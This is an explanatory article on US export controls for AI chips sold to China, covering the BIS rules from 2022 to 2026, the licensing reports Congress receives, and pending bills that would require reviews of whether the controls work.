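# Effectiveness reviews, reporting duties and sunset clauses in AI chip export control law

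## AI chip export controls and who decides them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to certain buyers, without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models, mainly to keep the most powerful chips out of China. The executive branch wrote those limits and has since both tightened and loosened them. Members of Congress have responded with bills that would require the government to report on the controls or judge whether they work, tie export limits to a yearly assessment, or let restrictions expire unless they are renewed.

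### How the controls work

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones, and AMD is a smaller rival. The design suits AI because a model is, mechanically, a huge table of numbers, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplication. During training, software processes vast amounts of text or images and adjusts the numbers after each batch. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips weeks or months. A finished model needs far less computation for each answer, but every request requires more, so a service with millions of users also needs many chips.

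"Compute" means the total processing capacity available for training and running AI models. A developer with less of it must train smaller models, wait longer, serve fewer people or find more efficient methods. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development might therefore start by restricting its access to chips.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a permanent statute in which Congress gave the president broad power to restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. Congress left the executive branch to make most decisions about which items to control, for which destinations and on what conditions. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect,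 so a new limit can bind exporters the day it is published.

BIS can adjust a control at several points. Its Commerce Control List describes restricted items by their technical features. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. For each entry, the regulations name the destinations for which exporters need a licence, meaning government permission for a particular export. A review policy sets how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies that need licences even for items that other buyers can get freely. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that factories abroad make with American technology. Without this rule, the chip limits would have little effect, because a Taiwanese company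 makes most of Nvidia's chips.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of computing speed. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's TPP by choosing the precision at which it quotes the speed.

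### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. BIS has described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The rule closed the Chinese market to Nvidia's A100 and H100, but it covered a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

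On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It kept the 2022 licence requirements but replaced the link-speed test with two measures, TPP, with a main threshold of 4,800, and performance density, which is TPP relative to chip area. The density measure catches small chips that a buyer could combine. Based on press reports at the time, trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg expected further updates at least once a year (*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). Nvidia redesigned its chips again and announced the H20 the following month. The H20 had a TPP of about 2,400, half the main threshold, and fast memory that made it useful for running models.

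The US government changed its rules on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China twice in 2025, without any change to the chip. In the spring, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for these sales. In August, BIS approved them on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service identified two possible legal obstacles to that arrangement: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge fees for licences. BIS also imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software, then withdrew it in July 2025 after China agreed in trade talks to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

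In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. According to US officials cited in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*, the secretaries of state and the Treasury thought Donald Trump agreed with the stricter regime they were devising. The policy changed after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Trump and recommended the sales.

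BIS turned the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. For chips at or below the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications. The exporter must also certify that American customers will face no delay, and that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau stays below half of what it ships to American customers. If a company shipped only H200s and had delivered 100,000 to American customers, it could export fewer than 50,000 to China and Macau. The next day the president added a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers.

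Congress learned late about much of the licensing that followed. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of 11 May. It adds that none had shipped by that date and that Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

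The committee also questioned a senior Nvidia lawyer about how the department had settled the licence conditions. According to the committee's summary of the testimony, covered in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Commerce sent draft conditions to Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and that the result protected national security.

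The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chinese companies had been renting time on restricted chips in data centres outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, counted across linked sites, and notes that operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is consistent with a TPP of nearly 16,000 per chip.

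The official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists further changes. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. The data centre restriction does not cover systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

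Even within the executive branch, the decision-makers for the remote access rule were unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations remarked in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

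The November rule's legal basis is also contestable. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS issued the rule without that legislation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to assert a broader power under ECRA than BIS had previously exercised.

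Congress voted on none of these changes, including the 15% share, the H200 licences and the data centre rule. It voted in 2018 to delegate the power, and it votes on BIS's budget, which for fiscal 2026 set aside at least $10 million to enforce the limits on advanced chips. The delegation let BIS close the A800 gap without waiting for a bill, and it also let a president open sales of a much stronger chip within weeks of deciding to.

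### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress may soon set some of the limits itself through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that authorises military spending and policy. Lawmakers like to attach other measures to it because some version has passed every year for half a century. An effort to add three export control measures was under way by July 2026, when Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

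On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that all three bills had received the last internal approval they needed, from Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland describes the block as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the tools that Dutch, Japanese and other companies sell to Chinese chipmakers.

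As of 5 December, there was no report that the final NDAA text had been released, that either chamber had voted on it or that the president had signed it. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step on a placeholder bill that would carry government funding and possibly the NDAA. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) quotes Thune saying that the text needed to appear that weekend if Congress was to act before funding runs out on 11 December.

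Most of the open disputes concern matters other than chips. Some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war with Iran, and Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes a further dispute over military cooperation with Israel. Mint reports that the White House has signalled it will support some of the chip measures. A year earlier, the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The chip measures therefore seem more likely to fail because the whole package fails than because of opposition to them. If they fail, they lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

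### Five legal devices

Proposals on chip controls would involve Congress in these decisions through statutory bans and five other mechanisms. A reporting duty requires an agency to give Congress specified facts, such as the number of licences it granted, by a set date. An effectiveness review is a report that must judge whether a control achieved its purpose, such as slowing Chinese AI development. An assessment that sets a limit turns an official finding directly into a rule. For example, an estimate of what China can make itself might determine the fastest chip that American companies may sell there. Certification before approval blocks an export until a named official formally states that it meets a legal condition. A sunset clause ends a rule, power or duty on a set date unless someone with the authority to do so renews it.

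## Reports on licensing that Congress already requires

A reporting duty interferes least with the executive of the five devices, because officials can still grant or refuse any licence as long as they account for the decision afterwards. How much Congress learns depends on what the statute requires the report to include and what the agency records. A licence application lists the seller, buyer, item and price, so a report compiled from applications can show which sales officials allowed, but not whether the chips arrived or what the buyer did with them.

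ECRA requires two reports on licensing from BIS. It has required a general annual report since 2018 and, since August 2025, a list of licence applications that involve certain blacklisted buyers.

### The annual report under ECRA

Section 4824 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress by 31 December on how the department carried out ECRA in the preceding fiscal year. The report must review nine subjects, including the effect of the controls "in addressing threats to the national security or foreign policy of the United States" and their impact on American scientific and technological leadership. The other seven are mostly administrative, such as rule changes, enforcement, help for exporters and approved licences for "proscribed persons". The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

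On a literal reading, Congress has therefore required an effectiveness review of export controls since 2018. But the section does not define "review", set a measure of effect, require data or set any consequence for a poor result, so a sentence or two on each subject may be enough to comply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 covers the effect of export controls on national security in one sentence. BIS calls the impact "positive", saying that controls kept sensitive goods from "parties of concern" while supporting legitimate trade, but it offers no evidence. It also calls the impact on technological leadership positive, citing the AI partnership deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as its example. Neither passage mentions China. BIS lists its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, but not its approval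 of H20 sales in August of the same fiscal year.

The report is more informative where the statute asks for figures. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, taking 62 days on average. During the fiscal year it made 1,840 end-use checks, which are inspections to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or is using the goods as promised. All but 54 took place after shipment. BIS does not say how many concerned AI chips.

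Reporting on licences for proscribed persons, BIS writes that it granted 16 new licences to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. The monthly rate fell from about 44 over the administration's four years to fewer than two over the nine months in 2025. BIS does not name the recipients of the 16 licences or give the items and values the licences covered.

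ECRA's policy statement, in section 4811 of the U.S. Code, has stronger wording. It states that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and that the impact of export controls on this leadership "must be evaluated on an ongoing basis and applied in imposing controls". This makes evaluation mandatory but doesn't specify who must do it, by when, or who must receive it, so an internal memo might be enough. The evaluation also concerns harm to the United States, such as lost sales that would have paid for research, so an official could complete it without considering whether a control had slowed China.

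Section 4811 also allows the government to use its ECRA powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. It is doubtful that a court could hold BIS to that limit, since ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. If a court could, the evaluation would matter a good deal.

ECRA also requires the president, under section 4821 of the U.S. Code, to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before any proposed change to the export regulations and to explain the change's "intent and rationale". The section sets no minimum notice period, so notice on the morning of publication may be enough.

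Congress required more of the yearly report under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ECRA replaced. The report had to contain "detailed information" on its subjects, according to the U.S. Code's *Annual report* (2014). Where the United States controlled goods more strictly than its partners did, the president also had to give reasons for continuing those controls and estimate their economic impact on each affected industry, according to Justia's text. ECRA's annual report section has no equivalent of this rule, which would probably have applied to the AI chip limits that the United States adopted on its own in October 2022.

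### The 2025 transparency law

The second duty came from complaints by Senators Jim Banks and Mark Warner that BIS disclosed too little about the licences it approved, the goods companies exported and the reasons for its decisions, according to Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025). The House passed the companion to their bill by voice vote, and Trump signed it on 19 August 2025.

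The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Secretary of Commerce to report every year to the same two committees. For each application it covers, the report must give:

- the applicant's name
- a brief description of the item, with its control list number and the reason for control
- the end user's name and location
- an estimated value
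- the decision and the date of submission

The report must also contain the date, place and result of end-use checks, and aggregate statistics on the applications. These fields address only the first of the senators' complaints. The law does not require the report to include how many units the exporter wanted to sell, how many it shipped, what conditions BIS attached or the reasons for BIS's decision.

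The law covers an application only if the buyer is located in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, and is on either the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List. The report therefore excludes applications to supply an unlisted Chinese company or a data centre in Malaysia, whoever rents the chips there. Being on the Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies does not by itself bring a buyer within the law.

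Most of the report is confidential. The law exempts everything except the aggregate statistics from public disclosure, and it does not require BIS to publish those. BIS must also leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation, even from the committees' copy. Exporters still worry about leaks. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a company could sue after a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered.

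Section 4820 of the U.S. Code allows confidential licensing information to be made public in two ways. The Secretary may publish it after deciding that release is in the national interest, and a congressional committee may publish it if the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". The section also lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee demand any licensing information from BIS at any time. *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress*, a legal analysis published on Mondaq, therefore concludes that the 2025 law gave Congress no new access. Congress should now receive the information every year without having to ask.

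### Warren's request and Mast's disclosure

BIS had to send Congress the first of these reports by 19 August 2026. The public's information about chip licensing that year came instead from records requested and released under older powers.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used the power to request information on 23 July. The committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) summarises her letter, which concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a front company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that foundries must presume such chips need an export licence unless the foundries have carried out specified checks. The presumption relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement, which BIS said in May 2025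 it would not enforce. Warren argued that front companies in third countries could now place such orders again and demanded documents on the gap.

Her request shows that the minority party can use the statute without the majority's consent. The power covers information "obtained" under the export rules, which clearly includes licence applications but may not include BIS's internal reasons for leaving a gap open. Any report based on licensing is also limited, because when a gap in the controls lets a shipment go without a licence, the exporter files no application and BIS has no licence record to hand over.

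On 19 November, House Foreign Affairs chair Brian Mast published the AI chip licence records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 of them, as Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

BIS had thus approved about 26% of the chips that companies requested, but it had not necessarily refused the rest, because some applications were probably still pending. Nvidia filed one for 40,800 chips on 6 April, five weeks before the records end, and BIS took about nine weeks on average to process an application in 2025.

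Tencent and ByteDance, with their subsidiaries, each accounted for about 150,000 of the approved chips. The ride-hailing company DiDi accounted for nearly 100,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, calling it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military firms. That percentage is right for the Pentagon's list as it stood in November. But RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period in the records. McGuire's criticism applies in full to Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025 and was the only one of these four companies listed when BIS approved the sales. Tencent's share of the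 chips was about 17%.

The names in the records let outsiders check what exporters had told the government, which aggregate statistics would not have allowed. Exporters rated the risk of diversion to other users as "low" in every application, according to the committee. RedState, a conservative outlet, compared this with an investigation by the New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, which found that the intended buyer of the 40,800 chips belongs to a group that also controls a maker of components for Chinese missiles and radar. Nvidia says that it never shipped an H200 to this buyer and will not do so. Times reporters also visited the listed offices of two companies that Nvidia had named as installers and found them empty.

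A BIS spokesperson responded that the agency had already shared both approved and rejected applications with Congress, Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. If so, the committee may have had at least some of these figures for a while, and it was partly responsible for the delay in making them public.

### Approvals, deliveries and effects

A licence permits a sale but does not require it. The approved orders that Mathur lists are marked "not shipped" in the records. Outlook India reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia later told investors that it had shipped a fraction of what its licences allowed, and it has since stopped. AMD did not immediately comment when the records came out, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*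 described the number delivered as unclear. On this evidence China received far fewer than 879,868 chips, but there is no published count.

The committee's earlier releases had the same weakness. In October 2021 it published data on licences to supply Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from November 2020 to April 2021. The licences were worth about $103 billion in total, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The Commerce Department replied that companies use only about half of all licences. Of the 301 licences, 201 were for non-sensitive goods that needed permission only because the buyer was on the Entity List. The department called the data an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicising licensing. That is a fair objection to six months of data that members of Congress chose to publish, and a good argument for reports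 that cover every year in the same form.

Another release, in 2023, covered the first quarter of 2022. The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) reports that BIS decided 242 applications concerning companies on the Entity List, approving 192, refusing 19 and returning 31 without action. BIS pointed out that exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed, so a low refusal rate can mean either that officials are lenient or that exporters do not bother with hopeless applications. The three releases cannot show a trend because the first two count licences and dollars across all kinds of goods, while the third counts AI chips.

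An exact count of deliveries would not measure the effect on Chinese AI, because that effect also depends on what buyers would have done without the chips. Suppose Alibaba received its 75,000 chips. If it would otherwise have rented the same capacity in Malaysia, the sale only changed where its computing takes place. If it could otherwise have bought only a smaller number of slower Chinese chips, the sale greatly increased its computing capacity. The effect of a refusal is also hard to judge, because the buyer may find a substitute. Neither ECRA's annual reporting provision nor the 2025 law requires BIS to collect evidence about buyers' alternatives.

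### Late reports, scattered data and few staff

BIS seems to have missed the 31 December deadline for its fiscal 2025 annual report. The published version is undated but mentions an indictment from March 2026, so BIS finished it at least two months late, though Congress may have received an earlier version. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 may explain part of the delay.

By early December there was no public sign that BIS had delivered the first report under the 2025 law, but nearly all the contents would be confidential, so the committees could have received it without any public notice. The law also makes the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations", which gives the department an excuse not to report if it is short of money.

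The agency's capacity is a constraint. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American communications networks and connected vehicles. The division that reviews export licences and writes the rules grew only from 217 positions to 218. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS had not produced a long-term staffing plan since 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017.

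GAO also found that BIS keeps licensing information in several classified and unclassified systems. The Defense, Energy and State departments also review applications, but BIS does not give them ready access to all the relevant information. Their officials told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Congress would not learn of such a dispute from the report the 2025 law requires, because that report does not have to include licence conditions. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's four recommendations, which included long-term staffing plans and consultation before BIS changes conditions.

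The situation may have worsened since then. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes significant staff turnover and slower licensing. BIS's figures show only a slight slowdown, from an average of 60 days in 2024 to 62 in 2025, but an average across 30,500 applications could hide long waits for particular goods.

Congress knows less about chip deliveries than about licence approvals, and the pending defence bill could narrow that gap. The package includes the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The act's tracking requirement would produce records that a licence application cannot contain, but Congress would benefit only if BIS had to pass them on. The final text, which Congress has not yet released, will determine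 whether BIS must do so and whether the MATCH Act includes any reporting duties.

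## Proposals to review whether the controls work

Unlike a licensing report, an effectiveness review must conclude whether the controls worked. Its author must state what BIS wanted the chip controls to achieve, establish what happened to Chinese computing capacity and AI, and judge how far the controls were responsible. ECRA's annual reporting requirement calls for something similar in principle, but it does not require evidence.

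Two bills in the current Congress would require much more. The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act would require a single assessment of whether each chip control works. The China AI Power Report Act would require yearly reports, but these would mostly measure China's AI industry.

### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 8287, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, in the US House of Representatives in April 2026. The bill would require the head of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) to report to Congress within 360 days. INR would have to coordinate with BIS and with the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies.

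The report would begin with an inventory of all US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment destined for China. Each entry would give the date of the control, whether allies have adopted it, and whether it restricts a technology, a use or a user. The TPP threshold restricts a technology, for instance, while the Entity List restricts users. INR would then analyse each control, with figures where practicable, under these headings:

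- its original purpose
- its effect on China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
- its effect on China's ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips, and on the revenue and market share of the Chinese chip industry
- its effect on Chinese AI, including computing capacity and the use of models
- its effect on American companies' sales and on long-term US technological leadership
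- whether comparable products from other suppliers have undermined it
- whether it "has been and remains effective in achieving its stated national security objective"

The verdict, which is the last item, depends on how INR interprets the first. BIS has said the 2022 rule aims partly to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips. If China obtained fewer chips but its developers learned to do the same work with less computing, INR could call the rule effective even though Chinese AI had not slowed. Readers would have to look under the AI heading to learn that it had not slowed.

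INR would also have to determine who picked up any sales that American companies lost. If Chinese factories bought Japanese machines instead of American ones, the remedy might be to persuade Japan to adopt the same control. If they bought Chinese machines, the control may have helped finance a competitor, which is harder to reverse. The bill also requires INR to separate Chinese suppliers from allied ones when it assesses foreign availability.

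INR would review each control, then name the most successful ones and list any that had both failed to constrain China and disproportionately harmed American industry. It would have to explain why each control on that list had failed. The report would end with recommendations for refining the rules, improving enforcement and closing loopholes.

INR's report "shall include" the inventory, but it "should detail" everything else about each control, including the verdict. Drafters generally use "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation, so INR could argue that the individual verdicts are optional. It would still have to make some judgments, because another "shall" covers the lists of successful and failed controls.

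The scope may also be too narrow. The inventory covers controls on goods destined for China, but the November 2026 data centre rule concerns chips that stay in other countries. INR could therefore leave out the government's main response to Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad. INR would also have to separate the overlapping effects of different controls, such as the limits on chips and the limits on chipmaking machines. The bill does not prescribe a method for this, and it would not require BIS to change a control that INR judged a failure.

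### The committee vote and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. According to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), members adopted one amendment from Stanton by voice vote and rejected another by 25 votes to 19. The summary does not describe either amendment. The rejection was probably a party-line vote, since Stanton belonged to the minority party and the committee approved a contested Republican bill by the same margin that day. If so, the parties agreed that there should be a review but disagreed about some of its terms.

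In June Stanton tried to add the review to the annual defence bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), repeats the reporting section of the original bill word for word, so it still provides for a single report and omits any changes the committee made to that section in April.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists three chip measures as cleared for the final defence package, and neither review bill is among them. Negotiators could still have put a review elsewhere in the text. If they have not, both bills will almost certainly lapse in January. Stanton's bill may do well in the next Congress because Gregory Meeks, one of its cosponsors and the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to become chair when his party takes control of the House.

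### The China AI Power Report Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this bill by 47 votes to 0 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Its sponsor, James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, said the report would cover China's entire AI ecosystem. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a Senate version in August. Both versions require a first report within 180 days of enactment and three more at yearly intervals.

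As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) would require the Secretary of Commerce to report on 16 subjects. For chips from designers such as Huawei, the report would cover processing power, memory, manufacturing cost, the number made in the past year and projected output for the next. For chip factories, it would cover monthly capacity and yield (the share of chips that are usable). For leading Chinese AI models, it would cover the computing used in training and how the developers got their chips. The secretary would also have to estimate how many restricted American chips smugglers and others have diverted to China, and what percentage of the country's total computing capacity those chips provide. Where possible, the report would have to compare Chinese figures with American and allied ones.

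These figures would greatly improve public knowledge of Chinese AI, but most of them would not show what effect the controls had. Suppose Commerce reported that Chinese companies made one million AI chips in a year, up from 600,000. That would be compatible with a supporter's claim that the companies would have made two million if they had been free to buy the best chipmaking machines. It would also be compatible with a critic's claim that they would have made far fewer if Chinese buyers had been free to buy Nvidia's chips.

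The last of the 16 subjects would, however, require Commerce to assess every year how effective US export controls are "in restricting access by China" to technologies relevant to AI. Commerce could answer that the controls had kept nearly all of Nvidia's best chips out of China, without considering whether they had slowed Chinese AI development. The accompanying recommendations would have to "strengthen export controls and enforcement", so an official who concluded that a control did more harm than good would have no obvious place in the report to propose dropping it.

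The U.S. Senate version, the *China AI Power Report Act*, keeps the assessment of access and makes the Secretary of State a joint author. The two departments would reuse existing intelligence where they could and brief the committees within 90 days of delivering each report.

Neither bill would give Congress regular assessments of whether the controls had slowed Chinese AI. H.R. 8287 would require only one report on the controls' effect on Chinese AI, and the recurring reports under the China AI Power Report Act would assess only access.

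Several other proposals call for narrower reports. A House draft of the State Department's 2027 funding bill would require a report within 180 days on China's progress in AI, measured on public benchmarks and compared with American systems, according to 陳's article *首次！美眾議院將立法要求全面性評估陸AI發展 欲摸底誰是中國AI老大*. A substitute text of the MATCH Act from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require yearly reports identifying the chipmaking equipment for which China depends most on foreign suppliers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, would use a yearly process to set a "rolling annual standard" for chip sales.

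### The case for a regular verdict, and the objections

The sponsors' statements and the two bills together make a case for regular reviews. Export limits change often, so evidence about them soon goes out of date. Officials and companies make conflicting claims about the results, and Congress lacks the data to judge between them. A regular public assessment of whether the controls work would therefore lead to better decisions.

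Frequent changes to the limits, such as the 2025 reversals on the H20 and H200, make a review harder to write. Chips that a Chinese company bought in 2023 keep working for years, so a new limit takes time to have its full effect, and BIS may replace it before then. A yearly report could therefore come too early to measure a rule's full effect, or after the rule was gone.

Congress could reduce this problem by leaving the limits unchanged for a while. The January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have fixed its chip thresholds for at least 24 months. Khawam (2026) observes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that this would give Congress time to evaluate the results. Fixing the thresholds would also delay any correction if they turned out to be wrong.

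Claims about the controls' results conflict. According to Khawam, White House adviser David Sacks argues that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than pushing China to build its own. On this view, strict controls have cost American companies revenue and let Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival Cambricon gain market share. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that stops it from overtaking the United States. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the controls, quotes former official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

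Sacks and Pottinger could both be right about the facts. Huawei may be selling more chips because Nvidia is selling fewer, while China as a whole remains short of them. RAND's *Full Stack* (June 2025) found that the controls limited the computing available to Chinese developers, but that Chinese models were still closing the performance gap with American ones. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh a shortage now against a stronger Chinese chip industry later. A review could measure the shortage and Huawei's growth, but officials would still have to judge whether the shortage justified the growth.

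Some of the evidence also supports opposite conclusions. FDD Action cites an indictment over the smuggling of more than $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, and a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips. The group takes this as a sign of how badly China needs American chips, but a critic could take it as a sign that the controls let chips through. The yearly estimate of diverted chips in Moylan's bill would help here, because smuggling that supplied 2% of China's computing capacity would support a very different judgment of the controls than smuggling that supplied 40%.

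Congressional committees can already demand licensing records from BIS, hold hearings and receive classified briefings, but they have no comparable right to the sales records of Chinese chipmakers or the internal forecasts of American ones. Rep. Greg Stanton told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that any assessment would need industry's input, because chip companies work directly with Chinese partners and see how Washington's decisions affect them, according to his office's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*.

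That is a good reason to consult the companies, but also to check what they provide. A company that wants to sell to China has an interest in reporting that a control has failed. AI developers have the opposite interest, since they compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips. The U.S. House bill requires INR to consult academics and think tanks as well as companies, which should help, but it does not require INR to disclose which findings rest on a company's own figures.

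The government may also lack some of the data that Congress wants. Chipmakers closely guard their factory yields, and official estimates of them could be far off. The U.S. House of Representatives version of the China AI Power Report Act requires the total number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each leading Chinese model has processed worldwide. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them privately, and even the developer doesn't know the total. An agency legally required to supply this number might publish a guess, which members of Congress could then quote as an official finding.

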